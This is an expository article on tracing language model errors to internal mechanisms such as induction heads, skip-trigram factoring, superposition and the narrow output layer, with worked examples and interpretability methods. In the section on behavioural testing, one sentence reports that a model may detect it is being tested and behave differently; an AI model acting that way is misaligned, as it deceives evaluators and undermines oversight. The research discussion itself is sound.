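# Tracing Language Model Errors to Compressed Internal Mechanisms

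## What it means to explain an error by a mechanism

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it scores how likely each token is to come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which compute these scores by passing the text so far through a stack of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the layers compute. Much of their work concerns tasks that models perform well, but the same methods should also help explain failures, some of which seem to have a specific internal cause.

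Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, can begin a list of the 88 constellations with 47 mostly correct entries and then write "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88, with the numbering still in order. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in seven of eight runs of that model on that prompt. Irrelevant words in a prompt cause a different kind of error. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of" correctly and with confidence. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting "Japan is in Asia", or just the word "Asia", before that sentence raised the probability that the model would complete it with "Asia".

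Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that if one component of a very small model makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because it stores each three-word pattern as a product of two-word patterns. They found many such cases in the weights. In a larger model, the other components may or may not cancel this push towards a wrong word.

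Elhage and colleagues judged the arrangement "likely a good trade for the model on balance" and also, in some sense, a bug. The claim examined here generalises their remark to say that a language model's characteristic errors are side effects of mechanisms that save capacity by treating separate cases alike. Training favours such mechanisms because they are right on average, but they fail on particular inputs. The claim could be false of any given error, because a network may also fail when training never found a solution that it had ample room to store. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace loops to imperfect learning, which need not involve any shortage of capacity.

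### From tokens to scores

The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. It converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The model answers wrongly when a wrong token's logit is higher than the right token's, and a small change in the logits can change the answer only when those two logits are close.

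Inside the model, each position in the text has its own vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is the residual stream. After $L$ layers it equals

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

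where $h_0$ is the encoding of the token, $a_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what its feed-forward part added. A final matrix turns $h_L$ into logits. Apart from a rescaling step, that last conversion is linear, so an analyst can split the logit of "Asia" into amounts that individual components contributed directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additive structure as central to the whole approach. The split covers direct contributions only. A component can also act through later ones that read what it wrote.

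Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has two parts that an analyst can study separately. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. A head attends to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines how an attended token affects the output. This effect depends only on the token and its weight, so two positions that attend equally to "keep" receive the same contribution from it, which is the source of the "keep in bay" error.

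The feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately. A layer multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to its activity. Researchers often associate these layers with recalling facts, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of their small models, although these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

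### An induction head at work

The induction head is the best-understood mechanism that spans more than one layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the head tends to continue with "sat on the mat". Two heads in different layers produce this continuation.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and writes a trace of what it finds there. The stream at "sat" now carries two pieces of information: this token is "sat", and the token before it was "cat".
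2. In a later layer, the QK circuit of the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with those traces. The best match is at "sat", so the head attends to "sat" and passes over the first "cat".
3. The OV circuit of the induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "sat".
4. After the model has produced "sat", the same comparison leads to "on", and so on through the phrase.

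The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences that no training text contained, so a model that has it doesn't need to store each phrase it might have to repeat. But the rule also applies where repetition is wrong. If the story should continue with "The cat yawned", the head still makes "sat" more likely, and other components have to outweigh it for the model to predict "yawned".

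Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In small models, switching these heads off greatly reduces how much the model benefits from earlier text. In large models, the evidence that they account for most of this benefit is mainly correlational.

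### Switching parts off and swapping their values

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and records what changes. The simplest replacement is zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the component's average output over many texts as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a loop stops when a neuron is silenced, the loop depended on that neuron for that input, but the ablation doesn't show what information the neuron carried. A component that is active on "The Colosseum is in" might carry the name of the landmark, the language of the sentence or the fact that a place should follow, and ablation removes all of it together. A small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim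 and Nanda cite a case in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, which means the head's contribution was more than three times what the ablation measured.

Patching puts in a specific value instead. An experimenter saves the model's internal values from a run on "The Louvre is in", then overwrites one value with its saved counterpart during a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the identity of the landmark matters. Copying values from a run without the behaviour into a run with it shows which components are necessary, while copying in the other direction shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a circuit in which a head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that receives both raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the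 neuron alone brings "Prize" back, so the sufficiency test misses the head that feeds it, while the necessity test finds both. In both directions, patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, and the result holds only for prompts like them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a further risk, that a copied value clashes with its new context and puts the network into a state it would not otherwise reach.

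When experiments like these single out a set of components, researchers propose the set as the circuit for a behaviour and test it by ablating everything else. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone then matches the full model on some chosen measure. A common choice is the average lead of the right answer's logit over the best wrong one, rescaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

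$$F = \frac{\bar m_{\text{circuit}} - \bar m_{\text{empty}}}{\bar m_{\text{model}} - \bar m_{\text{empty}}}$$

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-seeming changes in the ablation procedure often change a circuit's faithfulness score significantly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues give a clear example in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads picks out the recipient in prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The circuit's faithfulness is 0.956 when average values replace the activations outside it, but 0.644 when values from other prompts replace them.

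### Testing from the outside

Behavioural testing assesses a model using only its outputs on chosen inputs and the probabilities of those outputs. Barez and colleagues call it the default way of assessing deep learning systems and stress that it is fast, cheap and easy to scale. Its simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks lose their value when the questions leak into training data or when scores reach the maximum.

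Practitioners do more than score models on fixed exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) presents a method called CheckList, which uses three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are small sets of simple cases for a single ability. Invariance tests change something that should make no difference, such as a place name in a review, and check that the model's verdict stays the same. Directional tests change something that should matter and check that the answer moves in a stated way. Putting "Japan is in Asia" before a question about Greece is effectively an invariance test, because the added sentence should not change the answer.

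Testers also search for failures by having people or other models write inputs meant to provoke them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk from inputs that no one had tried. For each test query they measured how probable a harmful output was, even if the model had not produced one, and extrapolated from the ten highest values. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to supplement targeted evaluations and red-teaming by previewing how a candidate model behaves in realistic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly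 92 percent of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

A tester can also use the confidence that comes with an answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) examines the common practice of having a model answer only when its confidence is high. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits several decision models and finds that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.80 to 0.96, where 0.5 would be chance. Confidence is therefore a strong signal across groups of answers, but it does not guarantee that any one answer is correct. Of 728 Portuguese answers with a confidence of 1.00, four were wrong.

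The weakness of all these methods is that two models can give the same answers on every test input but compute them differently, one by a rule that generalises and the other by a shortcut. Barez and colleagues add that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Knowledge of mechanisms might help where these methods fall short, though obtaining it is slower and takes more computing and more of researchers' time.

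### Four standards

An explanation of an error can meet any of four standards, but it is often unclear which of them a claimed explanation meets.

- Locating the cause: changing a particular part of the model removes or alters the error, and comparable changes elsewhere do not.
- Reproducing the exact error: the proposed mechanism, run without the rest of the model, gives the same wrong answer as the full model.
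- Predicting the error: the account identifies, before anyone runs the model on them, new inputs on which it will go wrong.
- Predicting it better than behavioural testing: those forecasts beat what a tester could achieve with the same inputs, access to outputs only and similar effort.

Locating where an error arises is not enough to explain it. An ablation shows that a wrong word depended on some attention head, but not whether that head and its neighbours would have produced the word by themselves. The location can also be ambiguous. In Gemma 4 E2B, ablation pointed to layers 13 to 15 as the site where the repeated token enters the residual stream most directly, but the most effective edit was in layers 10 and 12. Lazaridis and colleagues take this to mean that the later layers commit the token, while a static edit has to act earlier to change whether the text enters a loop.

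High faithfulness does not show that a circuit reproduces the model's errors, because faithfulness is an average over mostly correct answers. GPT-2 small made 225 errors on one set of 26,000 name prompts, and the 26-head circuit gave the same wrong answer in only 14 percent of those cases.

A mechanism that reproduces errors may still be the wrong one. A complete copy of the model, for example, reproduces every error without explaining any. Zhang and colleagues found a simpler way to reproduce errors without explaining them. Their name task has two candidate answers, so the only possible error is choosing the wrong one. Shifting the logits towards that answer reproduced at least as many errors as replacing the ablated parts with values from error cases. A match on one family of prompts is also not enough to predict what will happen on another. Prediction requires a rule that holds for inputs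 that were not used to find it. The weights behind "keep in bay" provide a limited rule of this kind. They can be used to predict, before the model reads any text, which wrong words a head will favour, but not whether other components will cancel the head's effect.

A correct prediction can be made without knowing the mechanism. Niu and colleagues compared outputs with and without particular words in the prompt, found that a word becomes more probable when the prompt contains it, and then looked for the attention heads responsible. A tester who knows only this pattern can predict that "Asia" will become more probable in the question about Greece as well as someone who knows the heads. Knowing the heads is useful for weakening the effect, which happens when they are switched off. It improves the prediction only if it also helps identify the prompts on which the effect is strong enough to change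 the answer.

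## Errors that can be read from the weights of a one-layer model

A transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers is simple enough to write as a single formula, and the "keep in bay" error follows from that formula. Elhage and colleagues studied such models. A typical one had twelve 64-dimensional heads, a 768-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

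### The model as a sum of paths

Without its attention layer, a one-layer model can only encode the current token and convert the encoding into logits. The product $W_U W_E$ describes the model's whole behaviour, where the matrix $W_E$ encodes tokens and $W_U$ produces logits. This product is a table with one score for every pair of current token and next token. At best, the table approximates how often each token follows each other token in the training text. It can store that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but tokens before "Barack" don't affect the prediction.

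An attention layer adds a contribution from each token it attends to. Since the residual stream is a sum and the conversion to logits is linear, multiplying everything out gives another sum, in which each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. Let $b$ be the current token, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the tokens up to and including it, and $c$ a candidate for the next token. Then

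$$\text{logit}(c) = D(b,c) + \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \alpha_h(b,a_j)\,V_h(a_j,c)$$

The first term, $D$, is the direct path, the table of word pairs just described. The QK circuit of head $h$ determines the weight $\alpha_h(b,a_j)$, which is how strongly the head attends from the current token to $a_j$. $V_h(a_j,c)$ is how much the head's OV circuit would add to the logit of $c$ if the head attended only to $a_j$. The formula leaves out token positions, which a few heads depend on heavily, and some rescaling that does not affect the argument.

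For one head and one earlier token $a$, the contribution is therefore a product of two functions:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

The current token appears only in $f_1$ and the next token only in $f_2$. A skip-trigram is a pattern in which $a$ occurs somewhere before $b$, and $b$ comes directly before $c$. The head stores a very large number of skip-trigrams in this factored form, but it cannot record that $b$ and $c$ belong together after $a$.

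Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, arrived at the same form by studying linear attention, which skips the step that makes the attention weights add up to one. They proved that one layer can exactly represent any function in which each item receives, from every other item, a fixed vector multiplied by a strength that depends on the pair. To do the same, a fully connected linear network would need a number of parameters that grows with the square of the text's length. Attention needs fewer because it reuses one rule at every position. Because ordinary attention works on pairs, they also proposed HyperAttention, a module for interactions among three or more items.

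### Why "keep in mind" brings "keep in bay" with it

Suppose a head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current word is "in" or "at", and its OV circuit adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" at full attention. The head then adds the following amounts.

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keep … in | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

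Two of these four gains are useful, and the other two push the model towards phrases that nobody writes.

Different numbers would not help. By attending to "keep", the head favours "mind" over "bay" by

$$\alpha(b)\,\big[V(\text{mind}) - V(\text{bay})\big]$$

where $\alpha(b)$ is the attention that the current word $b$ gives to "keep". An attention weight is never negative, so the current word can change the size of this preference but not its direction. If the OV circuit adds 4 to "mind" and 2 to "bay", the head prefers "mind" after "in" and after "at" as well.

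The product of the two useful gains, for "in mind" and "at bay", also equals the product of the two harmful ones, for "in bay" and "at mind", because both products contain the same four numbers. If the useful gains are 2 each, the harmful ones must multiply to 4. A head can reduce the gain for "in bay" to 1, but the gain for "at mind" then rises to 4.

This analysis covers only what the head adds by attending to "keep". In the example, the other half of its attention goes to other tokens, possibly including "in" or "at" itself, which also contribute to the head's output.

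### What the model saves

A full table of skip-trigrams for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000³ entries, or 125 trillion. One of the heads described above has four matrices of 64 by 768 numbers, or about 197,000 weights, which is over 600 million times fewer. Part of this reduction comes from factoring the three-way table into two tables of 2.5 billion entries each, one for the QK circuit and one for the OV circuit, which together are 25,000 times smaller. The head then compresses both tables through its 64 dimensions, which reduces the storage by roughly another factor of 25,000 and can introduce errors of a different kind.

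The comparison somewhat overstates how much the head compresses. Its weights are useless without the matrices that encode tokens and produce logits, which add about 77 million numbers shared by all the heads. A full table would also consist almost entirely of entries for sequences that never occur, so a list of the useful exceptions would be much shorter.

The errors that come with this saving can add very little to the model's loss. Training minimises this loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that without the head the model gives "mind" a probability of 10 percent after "keep in" and "bay" 0.01 percent, while "mind" is correct half the time and "bay" never is. The head adds 2 to the logit of each word. This raises "mind" to 45 percent, which lowers the average loss by about 0.5. It also raises "bay" to about 0.05 percent,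 which adds only 0.0004 to the loss, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the error. But if the rest of the model already gave "bay" 5 percent, the same increase in its logit would add about 0.18, so these bugs matter most where the wrong word is already plausible for some other reason.

### What the tables contain

Elhage and colleagues searched the expanded tables for large entries. Some can be puzzling without the right knowledge. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text, one skip-trigram continues "K" with "nes", which makes sense as part of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Most of the entries they show involve copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit makes the head attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next.

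The researchers counted the copying heads by examining the eigenvectors of each OV table. An eigenvector here is a weighted group of tokens that the table maps back onto itself, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the group raises the logits of that same group. A random table should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying to a significant degree, which matched the researchers' own reading of the tables. They don't regard the measure as proof, since a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should be copying.

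Copying also accounts for some of the stranger bugs. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, usually stores a name together with the space before it, so " Ralph" is one token. At the start of a paragraph there is no space, and the name is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in this case and attend from "R" back to " Ralph", which makes "alph" more likely. Suppose a head has learned to complete "L" as "Lloyd" and "C" as "Catherine" when "Lloyd" has already appeared. By the arithmetic above, it must also push towards "Cloyd" and "Latherine". Elhage and colleagues found the association between Lloyd and Catherine in the weights and suspect that it comes from the actress and author Catherine Lloyd Burns. Another of their examples involves QCanvas, a class that handles pixmaps in the Qt programming library. They chose the published examples partly for interest but describe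 such bugs as very common.

The tables do not mark any entry as an error, so an analyst must decide which of a head's continuations are wrong. "Keep in mind" and "keep in bay" both appear in the weights as skip-trigrams, and recognizing the second as an error takes knowledge of English. The analyst also cannot reliably rank the errors by severity, because QK scores for different current words are not directly comparable.

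### How the rest of the model can hide or remove the error

The direct path can hide the bug. Suppose it adds 1 to "mind" and subtracts 1 from "bay" after "in", and does the reverse after "at". With the head's 2 logits added, each correct continuation totals 3 and each wrong one totals 1, so the correct word is about seven times as probable as the wrong one, other things being equal. But the direct path does not depend on "keep", so it lowers "bay" after "in" everywhere, including in "the lorry parked in bay 12", where "bay" is correct. Lowering a wrong pair such as "at mind" does almost no harm if the pair hardly ever occurs in any text.

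*Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformers* describes a case where such a blanket rule fails. The models were attention-only, had 5,000 to 10,000 parameters, and were trained on sequences made of one six-letter block repeated four times. Their weights showed that the direct path lowered the logit of the letter that had just appeared. This was right for most sequences, because letters rarely occurred twice in a row. It also led to the prediction that the models would do worse on blocks such as AABBCC, and they did. In a one-layer model modified to let it match on the preceding letter, the loss rose from 1.24 on random sequences to 2.31 on sequences with doubled letters. In a two-layer model, it rose from 1.40 to 2.31.

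The author predicted this failure from the weights of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 26 letters. Testing the model on doubled letters would also have revealed the failure, though nothing in the average loss suggests trying them. The author also predicted from the weights that the one-layer and two-layer models would behave differently on two different six-letter blocks in succession, a kind of sequence that neither was trained on. As predicted, the two-layer model strongly favored repeating the first block, and the one-layer model leaned towards repeating the second.

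The model can remove the bug, rather than hide it, by using two heads. One attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises "mind", and the other attends to "keep" only from "at" and raises "bay". Their outputs sum to 2 for each correct phrase and 0 for each wrong one. This doubles the number of heads, although each head can use its remaining capacity for other words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes from the AI company where Elhage and colleagues worked, describes the general problem. A single head makes errors if it stores several skip-trigrams that share a first token but need different outputs, because its OV circuit receives no information about which token is attending. When the researchers trained small models on more incompatible patterns than there were heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

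Something similar to the two-head repair occurs in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model yes-or-no questions about whether a banana is yellow or red. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and wrote a signal that the property was plausible. A different set did so when they clashed, and wrote a signal that the statement was discordant. A single head would have had trouble writing both signals, because the attended word was "banana" each time. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input that determines where these heads attend, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

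A feed-forward layer can also fix this bug, so the bug is unavoidable only in models that have nothing but attention. After attention has copied "keep" to the position of "in", a neuron can activate only when both words are present and make "mind" more likely for that combination alone. In a stream of 768 numbers, such a neuron needs about 1,500 weights, compared with 197,000 for another head. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) finds that bilinear feed-forward layers add terms to skip-trigrams in which the attended token and the current token interact, but the effect on wrong combinations such as "keep in bay" has not been measured.

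### The objection that tokens compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model as a set of word-pair and skip-trigram tables readable from the weights. Critics reply that this is not mathematically correct. A head's attention weights add up to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. The effect of a token such as "keep" therefore depends on the other tokens in the text.

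A made-up task shows that the difference is real. Each text starts with A or B, continues with C or D, and then has Q. The next letter is T after ACQ and BDQ, and F after ADQ and BCQ. Suppose each letter before Q adds a fixed amount to the lead of T over F, as in a sum of skip-trigrams. Predicting T after ACQ and BDQ requires the amounts for A and C to have a positive sum, and also those for B and D, so the total of all four must be positive. Predicting F after ADQ and BCQ requires A plus D and B plus C to be negative, so the same total must be negative. No set of skip-trigrams can therefore solve the task, even if Q adds a fixed amount of its own.

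A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task. If B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the head attends to C or D and writes T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B and the outputs swapped. Each head in effect follows an if-else rule, which it implements by giving B (or A, in the second head) a higher attention score than C or D.

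Trained models do learn such rules. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports on a two-head model whose output had to depend on which two of four signal tokens appeared in the text. The model solved the task perfectly. One head attended to token 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other head used the reverse order. The first head attended to 3 only when 2 was absent, so its output for 3 left out the answers that involve 2. Reading the OV entries for 3 one at a time is therefore misleading, because they make sense only given this order.

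Defenders of the skip-trigram description answer that it was meant as a vocabulary for pairs of entries in the QK and OV tables, and that competition is an interaction between skip-trigrams, which doesn't make the units wrong. They add that the claim of independence was about the heads, whose outputs do add. Elhage and colleagues had also noted that the attention pattern technically depends on all the tokens in the text. This reply is fair as far as the equations go, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one can read a one-layer model's behaviour from a list of skip-trigrams.

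The "keep in bay" result still holds despite the objection, because in any given text the attention to "keep" is a single non-negative number that multiplies the same OV entries. The size of the error is harder to predict, because it depends on the text as well as the weights. Suppose that "keep" receives half the attention because it has the same score as one rival token. If the text also contains a token whose score is 3 higher, the attention to "keep" drops to about 0.05, and all four gains shrink from 2 logits to 0.2.

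Competition also allows a repair that the skip-trigram picture leaves out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) revisits the models with incompatible patterns and reports that two heads are enough for a large number of skip-trigrams that share a first token, with no loss. The method works as follows for "keep".

1. One head always attends to the current word and raises its partner, "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at".
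2. The other head looks for "keep". If it finds "keep", it attends there and adds nothing.
3. If there is no "keep", the second head attends to the current word and subtracts exactly what the first head added.

The correct phrases gain only when "keep" is present, and the wrong ones never gain. The direct path could do the first head's work here, so in principle a single head is enough. The trained models did not divide the work this neatly, and each head took on a subset of the patterns. The method is also limited because it applies the same word pairs whenever it is active. It would need more heads to handle another first word after which "in" should lead to "bay" and "at" to "mind".

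### Larger models

Each head in a deep model still multiplies an attention weight by a function of what it attends to, but its inputs no longer represent single words. By the middle layers, the vector at "in" may already encode that "keep" came before, and a later component can make "mind" more likely on that basis alone. Kamath and colleagues found attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depended on several such features at once. In a text about Aunt Mary Sue, the second "Mary" attended to "Sue" partly because "Sue" had followed "Mary" earlier and partly because both words belonged to an aunt's name.

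Further work on attention at Anthropic casts doubt on whether the single head is the right unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each of its 100,000 features moved one kind of information along a weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they tied every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and many features linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They also concluded that where information moves and what is moved are probably coupled, and that analysts should study the two together.

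In the factored form, the weights in such a mixture can be negative, so the difference between two heads can reverse its preference between "mind" and "bay", although a single head never can. One head's tables may therefore imply an error that the layer as a whole does not make. The evidence for such mixtures is indirect, since it comes from how well the substitute reproduces the layer. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that is spread over several heads and hard to interpret in any one of them. They also leave open how often heads use competition to set priorities, which their method cannot detect because it examines one pair of tokens at a time.

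*HeadVis* also shows how hard it is to predict a head's behaviour correctly from a plausible interpretation. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does three unrelated jobs, including linking the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attention patterns and the features involved both suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Other heads may well cover the remaining years, but nothing in the earlier analysis had indicated this gap.

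Elhage and colleagues left open in 2021 how much the skip-trigram bugs increase a model's loss and whether the bugs persist to some extent in larger models. They expected other effects to mask the bugs only partly in larger models. No later work appears to have measured either. A researcher should be able to measure the increase in a one-layer model by canceling the unwanted combinations one by one and recomputing the loss. In a large model, the same test would first require a way to separate a head's unwanted contributions from the corrections that later layers make.

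## Other forms of compression that produce errors

An attention head pushes towards "keep in bay" because it stores three-word patterns in factored form. Transformers also save capacity in other ways. Their vectors represent more features than they have dimensions, one short vector determines the scores of the whole vocabulary, and each head condenses all the earlier text into a single weighted average. Researchers can derive what each form of compression makes impossible, but showing that it causes errors in trained models is much harder.

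### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether a clause describes music. Many researchers think that models represent features as directions in a vector space. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of a vector with that feature's direction. Features in perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other's readings, but a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a model stores more features than that by using directions that partly overlap.

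Suppose a model stores five on-or-off features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. When one feature is on, it has a reading of 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the two features further away have readings of −0.81. If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, the false readings disappear and the true one falls only to 0.69.

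The threshold fails when both neighbours of an absent feature are on. Their leaks add up to 0.62, which leaves a false reading of 0.31 after the subtraction. The two features that are on are 144° apart, so they nearly cancel each other. Each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold. The absent feature therefore appears to be on, and the two present ones appear to be off. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the two vectors add up to exactly 0.62 times the vector of the feature between them. Later layers receive the same input as if that feature alone were weakly on.

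The scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 1 percent of the time, one of the five harmful pairs occurs in about 1 input in 2,000. A model that represented two features with one dimension each and left out the other three would miss an active feature in about 3 inputs in 100.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress made-up features and reconstruct them. When all five features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. If exactly one feature is on, at full strength, the loss is

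$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $I_i$ is its importance, $b_i$ is the amount added before the threshold (−0.31 in the pentagon), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first sum is the loss from representing features poorly or not at all. The second is the loss from interference, which is zero in the pentagon. Without the ReLU, every overlap would add to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions would never reduce the total.

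Language models have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04. If 20 features are active, their combined interference with the reading of an absent feature is typically about 0.16, so a false reading takes an unlucky combination of several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm. Interference errors should therefore mostly affect rare features. A lack of training examples would also produce errors on rare features, which makes interference errors hard to identify.

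There is good evidence that trained language models share storage in this way. Jermyn and colleagues jointly trained one dictionary of features on two attention layers of their 18-layer model. It needed roughly half as many active features as two separate dictionaries for the same accuracy. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that whole circuits probably overlap as well, because circuits with entirely separate weights would soon use up the model's parameters. Neither study traced a wrong answer to interference, and Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what their toy models imply for real networks.

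Recent work on errors from superposition has focused on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network fail. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that these inputs exploit superposition, and found that training on them reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) investigated why, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks trained on altered inputs stored fewer features. In one experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, these networks dropped exactly the weak features at every level of sparsity, while networks with ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

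This fits a trade-off in which a network gives up features when the errors from storing them do more harm. But the experiment's design almost guaranteed the result. Judging from the published code, the alterations had a length of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an alteration could completely erase or fake any weak feature.

### A narrow output layer

The matrix that produces the logits has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector. If that vector has 768 entries and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model cannot set all the logits independently. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe this limit using a table of log-probabilities with a row for every token and a column for every possible preceding text. If the final vector has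 $d$ entries, the model's table has at most $d+1$ linearly independent columns, while the true table could have as many as there are tokens.

The smallest example has one entry, $h$, in the final vector and three tokens with output weights −1, 0.2 and 1. Their logits are $-h$, $0.2h$ and $h$. The third token has the highest logit when $h$ is positive, the first token has the highest when $h$ is negative, and all three tie when $h$ is zero. The second token can never rank first alone. Its weight is a weighted average of the other two, 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

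The same example shows how the limit makes a model treat different cases alike. Suppose the middle token always comes next after one text, but after another the first token comes next 40 percent of the time and the third 60 percent. For a given text, the loss is lowest when the average output weight under the model's probabilities equals the average under the true ones. The true average is 0.2 for both texts, so the best value of $h$ is the same for both, about 0.2. The model then gives the three tokens probabilities of 26, 34 and 40 percent after either text. The middle token's 34 percent is far too low after the first text and far too high after the second, where that token never comes next.

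Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that whenever a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all), some other token has a higher logit before the model adds any per-token constant. They looked for such interior words in small recurrent language models with 50 to 200 dimensions. In the weakest model, which had 50 dimensions, they took the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities in the training text. Those peaks averaged 0.004 percent, while the corresponding figure for other words was 44 percent. In a model that only counts three-word sequences, the peaks for the same interior words averaged 21 percent.

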